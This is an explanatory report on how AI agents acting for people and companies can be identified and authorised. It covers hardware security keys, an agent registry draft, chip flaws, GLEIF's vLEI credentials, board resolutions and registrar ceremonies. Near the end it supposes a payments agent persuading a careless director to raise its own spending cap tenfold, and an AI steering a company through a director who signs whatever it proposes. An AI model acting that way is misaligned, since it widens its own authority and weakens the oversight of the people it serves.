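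For a €90 order, this may be enough for the shop. It can block the key if the order turns out to be fraudulent, and it has some evidence to the contrary if Ana says she never had an agent.

### Drake's registry

Version 05 of Drake's draft, dated 27 October 2026, goes into much more detail about registering agents with hardware. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Drake runs 1id.com, a registrar that already enrols agents under the scheme, and so has an interest in its adoption.

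The design resembles the domain-name system. A governance authority would set the rules, one operator would keep the database, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Each agent would get a permanent identifier containing 20 random consonants. The identifier is deliberately meaningless so that nobody registers thousands of agents hoping to get an attractive name.

Drake sorts agents into five tiers by how well they protect their keys. An agent's behavior does not affect its tier.

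| Tier | Where the secret key is | Hard to copy? | One identity per physical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM, the security chip in many computers | Yes | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security key | Yes | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | Only with proof from the vendor | No |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's protected storage | Depends on the provider | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No | No |

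Ana's YubiKey would qualify as portable. To enrol it, the registrar takes the serial number from the maker's attestation, adds a code for the maker (giving something like "piv:yubico:26877085"), and hashes the result to get the device's fingerprint. The registry's operator compares the fingerprint with every one on record and refuses the enrolment if the device already backs another identity. The record is permanent, so nobody can retire an agent and use its device for a new one.

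TPMs need a more elaborate check, because one chip can contain several certified keys and its holder might try to claim an identity for each. Drake's solution is to accept only one kind of key, which the chip can regenerate from a built-in seed, and to make the chip regenerate it during enrolment. Drake has tried this on four TPMs, but the 1id.com service still uses an earlier method.

An agent can have more than one device, so if Ana loses her YubiKey, she can restore control with a second device that she enrolled earlier. If she has no second device, nobody can restore it, not even the registrar. Drake chose this because otherwise a thief could take over an identity by claiming to have lost the device. When an agent moves to a stronger group of tiers, for example from ordinary software to a security key, both keys must sign the same challenge, and the old key can never be used again. This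 "joint control" shows that somebody could use both keys for the change, but not who had the devices or whether they were in the same room.

Drake also proposes a "sponsor hold", in which the "sponsor" is the registrar, not a person who answers for the agent. Once an agent turns the hold on, it requires both the agent's signature and the registrar's release for certain changes, including adding or removing a device, moving to another registrar and retiring the identity. A thief with Ana's device and PIN could still sign as her agent but couldn't immediately lock her out by enrolling their own device. The registrar can block a change but can't make one, and it must publish the maximum time a release may take.

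Ana's main difficulty is that Drake's registry identifies agents, not their owners. It allows an agent to have no human operator, and the operator's contact details may not appear in the central record. So the tyre dealer would still have no one to sue. Nobody can revoke an identity, although shops and banks can refuse to accept it. Ana's statement would have to be a separate credential attached to the agent's identifier.

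The two jobs also need different keys. Under Drake's rules, an agent in the portable tier has to use its hardware key to show that its access tokens are its own. If that key required a touch every time, Ana would have to tap it all day, and the agent couldn't work while she slept. The agent therefore needs a key that never requires a touch, but such a key can't show that she approved what the agent did. Ana could keep one security key for herself and leave another plugged into the machine that runs the agent.

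### The cost of fake identities

An attacker can create a thousand software keys in seconds at almost no cost. In the May version of the draft, Drake argued that requiring a separate device for each identity would make large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". The October version makes a weaker claim. It relies on identities being costly to obtain and accountable once used, and doesn't guarantee a fixed ratio of identities to devices.

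At an assumed $50 a device, 1,000 identities cost $50,000. An attacker makes money only if the average identity brings in more than $50 before relying parties block it. Suppose a shop gives every new customer's agent a $10 voucher. The attacker would spend $50,000 to collect $10,000 in vouchers, so the requirement makes the fraud unprofitable. Someone selling fake reviews at $2 each would have to post more than 25 from each identity to profit, which is feasible on a poorly monitored website but probably not on one that checks for repeated posting. Because the fingerprints are permanent, the attacker can't re-enrol a blocked device.

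The requirement does almost nothing to stop a fraud that needs only one identity, because a swindler who wants €30,000 of tyres will readily pay $50. It also won't stop a government from running a propaganda campaign, for which $50,000 is a small budget.

Some attackers wouldn't have to buy devices. A criminal who controls 1,000 hacked computers may have 1,000 TPMs, and could probably enrol any that their owners hadn't already registered. The owners then couldn't use their own chips, because the reservations are permanent. A dishonest registrar is a bigger problem, since it could invent fingerprints for devices that don't exist. Drake acknowledges that the central database can't detect this and therefore doesn't limit the damage. The proposed remedies are audits, compliance tests and the removal of bad registrars, so the cost of a fake identity may depend more on how well registrars are supervised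 than on the price of a YubiKey.

Honest users would also have to buy devices. A freight company with 200 separately identified agents would need 200 of them, costing $10,000 in total, and somewhere to plug them in. Most agents that run in the cloud would end up in the virtual tier. If shops accept the lower tiers to avoid losing these customers, attackers can use those tiers too. A sensible shop might accept any tier for an ordinary paid order and require a physical device only for vouchers and reviews, where the number of identities matters.

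### ROCA and EUCLEAK

All of this assumes that the secret key stays in the device. Two flaws in products from Infineon, a German chipmaker, broke that assumption.

ROCA, a flaw made public in 2017, affected RSA keys generated by Infineon's software. An RSA secret key depends on two prime numbers. In the toy key, anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the secret 27. Splitting the number in a real key should be infeasible, but Infineon's software chose its primes by a shortcut that left a pattern, which made them much easier to find. An attacker needed only the public key and a lot of computing power, not access to the device.

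The flaw affected around 800,000 ID cards in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), a report by the state's information system authority, RIA. Researchers warned RIA on 30 August, and the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November. The cryptographers Bernstein and Lange estimated that graphics cards might cut the average energy cost of breaking a 2048-bit key to $2,000, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017). Breaking all 760,000 at that price would have cost about $1.5 billion, but breaking one would have been worthwhile for anyone who could use it to obtain €30,000 of tyres.

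Estonia repaired the cards without replacing them. A software update let people renew their certificates at home or at a police service point, and 327,000 had done so by early December. Cards not updated by the end of March 2018 would permanently lose their certificates. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says the damage would have been much worse if the cards had contained only one cryptographic library. It puts the worldwide total at no fewer than a billion affected chips, including TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. Some uses of the YubiKey 4 were also affected, according to Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue*.

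In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) described a different flaw, this one in Infineon's implementation of the signature scheme ECDSA. Every ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, k, as well as the permanent secret key, d. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, chosen so that k × s and h + (r × d) leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number, where h is the hash of the message.

Suppose the fixed number is 23, the hash is 13 and the signature is r = 9, s = 6. An attacker who learns that k was 5 can multiply it by s to get 30, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. So 13 + (9 × d) must also leave 7. The only value of d below 23 that works is 7, since 13 + 63 = 76. The attacker now has the permanent key and can sign anything. Real ECDSA uses numbers with more than 70 digits, but the calculation is just as easy once k is known.

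Infineon's chips leaked k because one step of the calculation took slightly more or less time depending on k's value. Roche could measure the difference with an electromagnetic probe next to the chip. The attack on a YubiKey 5Ci required opening the plastic case, taking measurements for a few minutes, and then running about 24 hours of computation. Roche thought better engineering could reduce the computation to under an hour. The basic equipment cost around €10,000. The oscilloscope Roche used for the YubiKey measurements added another €30,000 but was probably unnecessary. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications.

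Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware 5.7, which began shipping on new devices in May 2024. Older YubiKeys can't take new firmware, so they remain vulnerable, and Yubico offered no replacement programme, according to its *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024). In the advisory, Yubico rates the problem as moderate, 4.9 on a ten-point scale, and advises owners to keep hold of their devices and deregister lost ones promptly. This is reasonable for Ana, because someone who wanted to order boots in her name would need her device for a while, expensive equipment and possibly her PIN. NinjaLab, Roche's company, says that using an affected key is still safer than using none.

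A registry has more reason to worry, because an attacker could use EUCLEAK on the attestation key that a YubiKey uses for FIDO, the login standard behind passkeys. Yubico warns that the attacker could then pass off a fraudulent device as a genuine YubiKey. If a registry relied on that attestation to count devices, one opened YubiKey might yield any number of fake ones, and the $50 price per identity would disappear. Drake's portable tier would have escaped this attack because it uses PIV attestation, for which Yubico's factory keys are RSA. But ROCA had broken RSA keys seven years earlier, so no choice of algorithm would have avoided both problems.

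Drake's draft provides for such failures by letting the governance authority declare a maker's evidence untrustworthy. Affected agents keep their identities and can usually keep operating, but they can't claim the tier until they requalify. An agent with a second device from another maker can switch to that one. Ana's spare should therefore come from a different brand, and preferably contain a different company's chip, since both flaws spread to many brands through Infineon.

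### Personhood credentials

Even a perfect device can't show how many people are involved. Ana can buy two YubiKeys and register as two owners. A personhood credential addresses this by showing that its holder is a distinct human, without giving a name. The issuer checks, for instance with a national identity register or an iris scan, that each applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a credential without revealing which one.

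The website also needs to recognise people who come back. In one common design, Ana's software combines a secret in her credential with the website's name and hashes the result to make a pseudonym. The boot shop always gets the same pseudonym for Ana, so she can't claim its new-customer voucher twice. A railway gets a different one, and the two companies can't match them to learn that they share a customer. If Ana extends the credential to her agent, the shop can allow one voucher per person, however many agents or devices that person has.

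Personhood credentials are better than hardware keys for vouchers, reviews and votes, where the number of people matters. Anyone with enough money can buy a thousand devices, but a thousand credentials should require a thousand people, although some of them may be willing to sell theirs. The credentials rely heavily on the issuer, which has to check everybody properly and exclude nobody who is entitled to one. Avizheh and colleagues simply assume that their system has such an issuer, a trusted authority that can distinguish humans from bots.

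A personhood credential is less useful than a name to someone with an unpaid invoice. In its strictest form it is useless, because it would only show that a human was behind the tyre order, which the dealer had little reason to doubt. If the designers let the issuer trace a pseudonym to a person under a court order, the dealer could sue, but the holder would have to trust the issuer not to trace it for other reasons. Keeping the credential's secret on a security key can make either version harder to steal, but it can't settle which version to choose.

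### The FIDO Alliance's work on agents

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on the missing standard for what Ana should sign. In an ordinary FIDO login, her device signs a website's challenge to show that she is there. The signature doesn't show which agent she wants to authorise, for what, or until when. If she gave the agent her login, the website couldn't distinguish it from her.

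On 28 April the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on three parts of the problem:

- how users give agents instructions that others can verify;
- how services check that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within its limits;
- how agents buy things within boundaries that users control.

A new authentication working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how users delegate to agents. An existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what a user authorised. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* adds that agents should be able to sign in without holding the user's credentials, and that users should be able to revoke an agent's access.

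FIDO's planned standards have a much better chance of wide adoption than Drake's draft because so many large companies are involved. But they were still at an early stage in September, when FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it remained unresolved who or what is on the other end of an agent's transaction, and how anyone would confirm it. The standards may answer only part of this, because a FIDO login shows that the same key was used again but doesn't identify its owner.

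## Board resolutions and a company's authority over its agents

The freight company can buy a security key, but the bank still has to find out whether the employee who touches it has the authority to commit the company. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026) gives the example of a licensed importer in Rotterdam and says that a hardware key alone can't prove that an agent represents it. Kech runs the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which manages a worldwide system of company identifiers and wants agents to use it.

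A company acts only through people, so the bank has to learn three things about an instruction:

1. the company exists;
2. the person who signed holds the office they claim;
3. that office carries the power they used.

Public registers usually list a company's directors, but no register shows whether the finance director may let software pay €40,000 to a new supplier. That depends on the company's articles (its internal rules) and on what its board has decided.

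### Actual and apparent authority

Actual authority is power that the company has given somebody, either in words or by appointing them to a job that normally includes it. If the board tells the finance director to approve invoices up to €50,000 and she approves one for €40,000, she has actual authority and the company owes the money.

Apparent authority is authority that an outsider reasonably believes someone has because of something the company itself said or did. Suppose the fleet manager has bought tyres from the same dealer for five years, and the company has always paid. In January the board forbids her to spend more than €10,000, but nobody tells the dealer. In February she orders tyres for €30,000. She has no actual authority for this order, but the company will probably have to pay because its conduct led the dealer to trust her.

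An AI agent doesn't gain authority to act for a freight company by naming the company as its principal in a profile it wrote itself, just as a stranger doesn't gain authority by claiming to be the company's fleet manager. A dealer would have a much better case that the company is bound by the agent's order if the company had already paid for three orders from the same agent.

Lawyers developed these rules for human agents, and it isn't settled how courts will apply them to software. But a company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

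Showing outsiders an agent's limits also protects the company. A dealer who has seen that the agent may spend at most €20,000 can't reasonably believe that it may spend €30,000.

### How a resolution reaches the bank

Banks have long asked companies for written proof of authority. The details vary by country, but the usual procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The directors vote at a meeting, or sign a written resolution without meeting.
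2. Somebody records the decision in the minutes.
3. The company secretary signs a certificate stating that the attached text is a true copy, that the board validly adopted it, and that it is still in force.
4. The company sends a list of authorised signatories, with their offices, specimen signatures and any rule that two of them must sign together.
5. The bank compares the names with the public register and puts the papers on file.

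The certificate is only as reliable as the secretary who signs it, so some banks want a second officer to sign it too. If the board later cancels the resolution, the bank will keep relying on its copy until somebody tells it about the change. A payments agent can send an instruction in less than a second, but the limits on its authority are in a scanned document that a bank employee has to read and type into another system.

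### A resolution for the payments agent

The freight company's board might adopt something like this:

1. The company authorises the software agent "Payments 1", which holds the key listed in the annex, to pay invoices in the company's name. The software house operates the agent for the company.
2. Payments 1 may pay only hauliers and fuel suppliers on the approved list, up to €20,000 an invoice and €250,000 a week. A clerk in accounts must first approve any invoice above €5,000.
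3. Payments 1 may not borrow, give guarantees or change the approved list. It may not pass its powers to another agent, except to buy currency for a payment that it could make itself.
4. The finance director is responsible for Payments 1 and will report on it to the board every three months. She may lower its limits. Only the board may raise them.
5. Any director, acting alone, may suspend or revoke this authority and must then tell the bank immediately.
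6. This authority ends on 30 June 2027 unless the board renews it.

Clause 1 identifies the agent by a key because anyone can call an agent "Payments 1". Many systems replace an agent's working key every few hours. The board can't meet that often, so the annex should list a longer-lasting key that certifies the working ones.

Clauses 4 and 5 make it easier to reduce the agent's powers than to increase them, because revoking the authority by mistake makes some payments late, while a director who could raise the limits alone, or a thief with that director's device, could cost the company much more.

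The weekly cap matters because someone who hijacked the agent could avoid the clerk by keeping each invoice to the €5,000 threshold. Fifty such invoices would use up the whole €250,000. The hijacker would also need control of an account on the approved list, which is why the agent mustn't be able to edit that list.

If the tyre dealer had seen this resolution before delivering €30,000 of tyres, clause 2 would have been enough reason to refuse the order. But the company may not want every haulier to know how much its agent can spend. It could send the full text to the bank and give suppliers a zero-knowledge proof that the agent's limit covers their invoice.

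### The verifiable LEI

The closest machine-readable equivalent to a board resolution is GLEIF's verifiable LEI, or vLEI. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, founded GLEIF in 2014 to run the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code unique to each legal entity. The vLEI adds a chain of signed credentials from GLEIF to a company and its officers. Extending it to agents is still a proposal.

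| Credential | Who issues it | Who receives it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer credential | GLEIF | A qualified issuer | GLEIF has admitted this issuer |
| Company credential | The qualified issuer | The freight company | The company with this LEI controls this identifier |
| Authorisation credential | The company's representatives | The qualified issuer | The company wants this person to have a credential for this role |
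| Officer credential | The qualified issuer | The finance director | This person holds this office |
| Agent mandate (proposed) | The finance director | The payments agent | The agent may do these things, within these limits |

At the top of the chain, GLEIF vets the issuers. According to GLEIF's *vLEI Issuer Qualification Agreement Appendix 5 Qualified vLEI Issuer Service Level Agreement* (2026), the vetting takes about three months and involves a self-assessment questionnaire, supporting documents and a test run. GLEIF repeats the review every year, again starting from a self-assessment, so a careless issuer might go unnoticed for some time. If GLEIF revokes an issuer's own credential, the credentials of that issuer's customers stop being valid 90 days later, so they have to find another issuer.

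Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), a company should appoint at least three representatives if it has enough suitable people. If it appoints two or more, at least two must sign for the company. Each representative must either pass an identity check that meets IAL2, a US government standard, or present an approved digital ID such as Singapore's Singpass.

The representatives then join a live session, typically a video call, with an employee of the issuer. The rules forbid video filters and avatars. The employee checks each person's identity credential and sends a challenge created for that session, similar to the one Ana's security key signed. The representatives sign it with their own keys while the employee watches for the signed responses. A second employee must approve the company's credential and sign it too.

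The issuer also has to verify that the finance director holds her office. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) tells issuers to look first in official public sources, such as a business register. If she isn't listed there, the company can supply notarised articles or board minutes, or a certificate of incumbency, which lists who holds which office. The issuer may not rely on uncertified papers or on web pages that only the company has pointed it to. If this evidence is insufficient, she can't have an officer credential, though the company may authorise a different credential for a role it defines itself.

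GLEIF's *Authorization vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires the company's representatives to sign an authorisation before the issuer can give someone a credential. The authorisation needs as many signatures as the company's own credential does. To remove that person, the representatives revoke the authorisation, and the issuer then revokes the credential.

This authorisation is the vLEI system's closest equivalent to a board resolution, but its signers needn't be directors, and it names a person and a role without setting any limits. The bank's software can therefore confirm that the company exists and who its finance director is, but not whether the board allows finance directors to hand payments over to software, which the bank also needed to learn. GLEIF's rules let companies link further credentials to an officer's credential, so the freight company could attach a signed copy of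 its resolution.

The rules also include a disclaimer that a valid credential doesn't mean the company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to deal with. But the company accepts liability if its representatives misuse their credentials. That might help an unpaid dealer, although a court would have to decide whether an outsider can rely on rules that the company agreed to with somebody else.

### GLEIF's proposed mandate for agents

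*Agentic AI in Payments*, GLEIF's discussion paper of September 2026, proposes an Agent Mandate Credential as the last link in the chain. In its main example, a chief financial officer allows a treasury agent to move foreign currency between accounts, up to a fixed amount and for a fixed period. The agent sends each payment instruction to a payment firm with the whole chain of credentials. Before paying, the firm checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the payment with the limits. The agent signs a record of each action and never holds the company's banking passwords.

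Even when an agent has a valid mandate, a particular payment may need to be stopped. The supplier may have been added to a sanctions list overnight, or the agent may have reached its weekly spending limit. GLEIF assigns these checks to a separate program, a policy engine, and considers five candidates to run it: the company's bank, the payment network, an identity network such as GLEIF's own, a specialist start-up, or the company itself. For the freight company, the bank looks like the best choice because it sees every payment from the account and a hijacked agent can't easily interfere with it. A company with accounts at two banks would have to divide the weekly limit between them.

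The proposal is far from usable. Nobody has defined the credential's exact fields or decided whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to another agent. The paper is inconsistent about whether the agent's limits belong in the mandate or in a second credential linked to it. Payment firms also have no standard interface for checking the chain.

Another unsolved problem is how to show that the running agent has the configuration the officer approved. The software house could replace the model inside Payments 1 and keep the same key. Every signature would still verify, and the agent would still comply with the resolution, but the board would never have considered the new model. The resolution could require the software house to report such changes, but the bank could not check whether it had.

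Uptake of the vLEI is hard to judge. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million active LEIs worldwide, which is not many given that Delaware's register alone holds about three-quarters as many businesses. Companies have to renew their LEIs, but GLEIF reports a renewal rate of only 57.1%. A company that lets its LEI lapse can't get a new officer credential until it renews.

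These figures are for LEIs, and far fewer companies are likely to have vLEIs. In GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*, the chair and chief executive mention six new vLEI issuers, all in the Asia-Pacific region, and 110 entries to the first vLEI hackathons, but don't say how many credentials have been issued. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a test with the Bank for International Settlements that covered account opening and payments for small firms. Most visible activity still seems to be trials like this one.

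### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The vLEI leaves the board's decision outside the system, in a document that people have to read. Blycha and colleagues want software to apply such documents directly. They argue that existing protocols don't establish whether anyone validly authorized an agent.

Their proposal of November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register each agent as a "legal object" tied to one or more identified legal persons. It would also cryptographically attach "smart legal instruments" to the agent. These documents define what the agent may do, in a form that software can evaluate whenever the agent acts. The freight company's resolution could be one of them. If Payments 1 tried to pay the tyre dealer, the software would check the payment against clause 2 and refuse it.

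An instrument can include a "legal context clause", which brings in the legislation and court decisions that apply at the time of each act. If a new sanctions law took effect, the agent would have to comply from that day, even if the board had last met months earlier.

This should work well for a spending cap or a list of suppliers. It is less clear how it would work for a clause that allows "reasonable" expenses, or for a court decision that lawyers disagree about. If an AI system interpreted the clause, the company would have a record that the payment was lawful, but a judge could still decide that it wasn't. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, leftover common-law liability and dealings with people outside the framework among AULA's limits. Their open questions include a formal threat model, a basis in legislation and empirical validation. The freight company could adopt the most useful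 part now by writing each limit in its resolution as a number or a list.

### The EU's proposed business wallet

The European Union is working on a legal basis for digital company mandates. The European Commission proposed European Business Wallets on 19 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published proposal for a Regulation* defines a wallet as a tool that stores and shares a company's verified identification data and attestations, and its legally recognised mandates. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 9 June 2026. KPMG (2026) expects the wallet to let companies sign documents and delegate authority with legal effect in any member state.

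The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reported that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had its own position, and that EU leaders wanted a final agreement before the end of 2026. Acts performed through a wallet would generally be equivalent to those done on paper, it reported, but national procedural requirements would still apply. A country that requires a notary for certain company decisions could presumably go on requiring one.

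Public bodies would have 24 months after the law enters into force to accept wallets, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes feedback period on Regulation*. Even if lawmakers reach a deal this year, the customs ministry might not have to accept an importer's wallet until 2029.

The Commission didn't design the wallet around AI agents. GLEIF argues that the wallet needs extra features for chains of delegation, and that a company shouldn't have to obtain a new credential whenever it changes an agent's powers. WE BUILD, a consortium that includes Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe, suggested in February 2026 that the EU extend the wallet to agents, but didn't specify an architecture. The freight company would already benefit from a recognised mandate for its finance director, because she could use it to sign the agent's mandate.

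### Companies that strain the method

A company with one director has nobody to countersign. GLEIF's rules allow this, so one woman can be the company's only representative and only officer, and can authorise the issuer to give her a credential. Although she is authorising herself, her resolution is still good evidence of authority, arguably better than a large company's, because no other director can dispute it. But a caller needs to deceive only her, and if she falls ill, there may be nobody who can revoke the agent's powers. The bank gets roughly the same assurance as it would from Ana's security key, plus an entry in a public register. It could reasonably set lower limits, or wait a day before accepting higher ones.

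If the freight company had 200 agents, its directors would not read 200 resolutions. They might approve "all agents used by the finance department, now or in future" at the end of a long meeting, without looking at the list. This would probably bind the company, since outsiders don't have to check how carefully a board read its papers. The directors could still have breached their duties to the company. Blycha and colleagues cite *ASIC v Healey* (2011), in which an Australian court found that directors had breached their duties by approving accounts that wrongly classified large short-term debts as long-term. The directors had relied on staff and auditors, but the court held that they should have read and understood the accounts themselves.

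Approving a class of agents can be sensible if the board also limits the class as a whole. At €20,000 a week each, 200 agents could spend €4 million a week, a total a director could miss when looking only at the limit for one agent. The board could cap the weekly total at €500,000 and let the finance director add agents to a signed list. The bank would then check that an agent's key was on the list, since a resolution about "all agents" doesn't identify any of them.

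Suppose the company dismisses its finance director. Her credential remains valid until the representatives revoke their authorisation and the issuer revokes the credential. GLEIF requires revocation when an officer leaves, but the company has to start the process. In the meantime, she could sign a mandate for an agent of her own. A payment firm that had dealt with her for years and hadn't heard of her dismissal could argue that she had apparent authority.

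If a company dismisses one of its only two representatives, the other probably can't revoke anything alone, because at least two must sign for the company. The company would first have to appoint a replacement and get the issuer to verify them. With three representatives and a threshold of two, the remaining two could act the same day.

Revoking her credential could also stop the payments agent. Its authority under the resolution comes from the board and continues after she leaves, but its mandate in GLEIF's design depends on her credential. Hauliers might go unpaid until her successor signed a new mandate. The company could prepare by having a second officer issue a reserve mandate.

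Payment firms add to the delay if they store the results of earlier checks to save time and money. GLEIF does not specify how old a stored result may be, or who should bear the loss if somebody has revoked the credential since the check. A sensible bank might use an hour-old result for a €300 fuel bill but check again before accepting a new mandate.

The last company lets an AI make its decisions. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so an ordinary Delaware corporation can't put an AI on its board. But it can appoint a human director who signs whatever the AI proposes. GLEIF's checks would not detect this, because the director can attend the video call, holds the office and uses her own key. The checks keep a human at the top of the chain but can't show that she made the decision.

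A director who signs without thinking still commits the company, so her carelessness may not matter to the tyre dealer. The bank should worry more, especially if the AI writes the resolution that sets its own limits. The payments agent might recommend raising its weekly cap from €250,000 to €2.5 million, with a persuasive memo about fuel prices, and the director might sign within a minute. The bank could telephone her and ask her to explain the increase before applying it.

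### The "Stripe, Inc" certificate

Even if every check succeeds, a relying party may have the wrong company in mind. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payments company. He then bought an Extended Validation certificate, a web certificate for which the issuer verifies the legal entity behind a site. The registration cost $100 and the certificate $77, according to Willison in *Extended Validation is Broken*. Apple's Safari browser displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of his page's address.

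*How Extended Validation Certificates Can Be Used to Scam* (Tsai, 2017) quotes a report by the journalist Dan Goodin, who noted that security professionals had been advising people to look for this kind of certificate. The certificate was accurate, because Carroll did control a Kentucky company called Stripe, Inc. The issuer, Comodo CA, revoked the certificate in March 2018. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* recounts that senior managers learned of the case after Carroll complained on social media.

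LEIs would have distinguished the two companies, since each legal entity has its own code. The freight company's bank has the right LEI on file and can have its software compare it with the one in each instruction, but a dealer who has never dealt with the freight company and recognises only its name has nothing to compare. A swindler could register a company with the same name in another country, obtain genuine credentials, pass a genuine resolution and order €30,000 of tyres within its terms. The dealer would know which company to sue, but it might have no assets besides the tyres. Before delivering, the dealer should get the freight company's LEI from a source other than the order, such as its head office by phone, or ask for payment in advance.

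## Registrar ceremonies and what a state office adds

A board resolution comes from the company that it describes. A dealer who has never traded with that company would like somebody independent to have checked the papers and the people. A registrar can do this, and if it follows a fixed, recorded procedure, that procedure is a registrar ceremony. A ceremony needs all of these:

- steps that somebody wrote down beforehand, in a fixed order;
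- named roles, so that each step has a person responsible for it;
- witnesses, or a log that the participants can't quietly alter;
- a record that people who weren't there can inspect.

Opening an account on a shopping website involves fixed steps but usually nothing else on the list. GLEIF's video call comes closer because it includes a live challenge and requires a second employee to approve the company's credential.

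### The internet's root key

The model for such ceremonies comes from the domain-name system, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who could forge its answers could send the freight company's customers to a fake website. Many domains therefore sign their answers under the DNSSEC standards, and their keys form a chain like the certificate chain that the bank checks. The root's key-signing key is at the top of this chain, so anyone who stole it could forge everything below.

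ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, looks after this key through its IANA function. The company Verisign has a separate key for signing the root's records day to day. IANA brings out the key-signing key about four times a year to sign the keys that the root will use next, in a ceremony that goes roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next calendar quarter, as CircleID (2023) explains.
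2. Two safe controllers open the safes that contain the equipment and the credentials for using it.
3. The credentials are smart cards in deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, one from the ceremony administrator and one from a volunteer called a crypto officer, according to the hosting company Stackscale.
4. Three of the seven smart cards activate the hardware security module, the device that holds the key.
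5. Verisign's representative confirms that the file is the one Verisign sent, and the device signs the keys in it.

An internal witness follows the script and writes down every departure from it. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also sets a dual-occupancy rule, under which a second pair stays in the ceremony room when the administrator and the witness go into the safe room. The device that holds the key never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers.

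The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA, so the officers have no employer to protect when they tell other engineers whether the ceremony went properly. People who don't trust the officers can check the scripts, audit logs and photographs that IANA publishes, and an outside auditor also checks the operation.

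The three-of-seven threshold balances the risk of theft against the risk of delay. Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. The risk would be 10% with one officer in sole charge, but the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is only 2.6%. If each officer instead has a 10% chance of missing the flight, the chance that fewer than three arrive is about 0.02%. Requiring five cards would swap the two figures, which would reduce the risk of theft but make the ceremony fail about one time in 40. Real officers aren't fully independent, since one government might put pressure on several of them, but three dishonest officers would still have to get past the staff and the safes.

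### What a ceremony adds to a signature

A registrar could run a smaller ceremony for the freight company's payments agent, Payments 1:

1. The company sends in the board resolution, the agent's public key and the finance director's name.
2. An employee looks the company up in the business register and telephones its head office, using a number that didn't come from the application.
3. The finance director visits the registrar with her passport, and a second employee checks it.
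4. She signs a fresh challenge with her hardware key. Payments 1 signs the same challenge with its own key.
5. Both employees approve the entry, and the registrar adds it to a public log.

The agent's signature in step 4 stops the company from registering a key that belongs to somebody else's agent. The log makes later changes to the entry detectable, because each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If a dishonest registrar altered an entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The registrar could recalculate every later hash, but anyone who had saved a recent one would notice. The registrar could log only a hash of the resolution to keep its payment limits private.

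The dealer now has evidence that the finance director came in person, as well as a signature from her device. Having to appear in person is a serious obstacle for a thief in another country. Someone has also checked her passport and the resolution against independent records. The registrar splits control between two employees, so a swindler would have to bribe or fool both.

A registrar who follows every step can still accept a good forged passport. The finance director might also be acting under a threat that nobody in the room can see, or be a straw sponsor with real documents. And the ceremony covers only the day it takes place, so it can't rule out a later change of model any more than the board resolution could.

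The registrar's job is also harder to check than IANA's. Anyone can verify the signatures from a root ceremony with the root's public key. A registrar's employees have to judge documents, and the registrar can't publish the finance director's passport. Its log can show who approved her and when, but not how carefully they examined her documents.

Ceremonies are also slow. If the registrar could hold eight a day, a freight company with 200 agents would take up 25 working days. The root's most valuable key signs other keys, which are used for daily work. A registrar could similarly verify the finance director in a full ceremony and let her add agents later with her hardware key. Adding agents would then be the weak step, because a thief with her device and PIN could do it without visiting the registrar.

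### How strictly to check a person

How closely the employees should examine the finance director depends on what could go wrong. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in 2025 as SP 800-63-4, set out three identity assurance levels (IALs) for verifying a person's identity.

| Level | What the checker does | Where it can happen | Plausible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Checks core details, such as name and date of birth, against reliable records, and takes some steps to link them to the applicant | Online or in person | Ana's shopping agent |
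| IAL2 | Requires stronger evidence, and compares it more rigorously with the applicant | Online or in person | The freight company's finance director |
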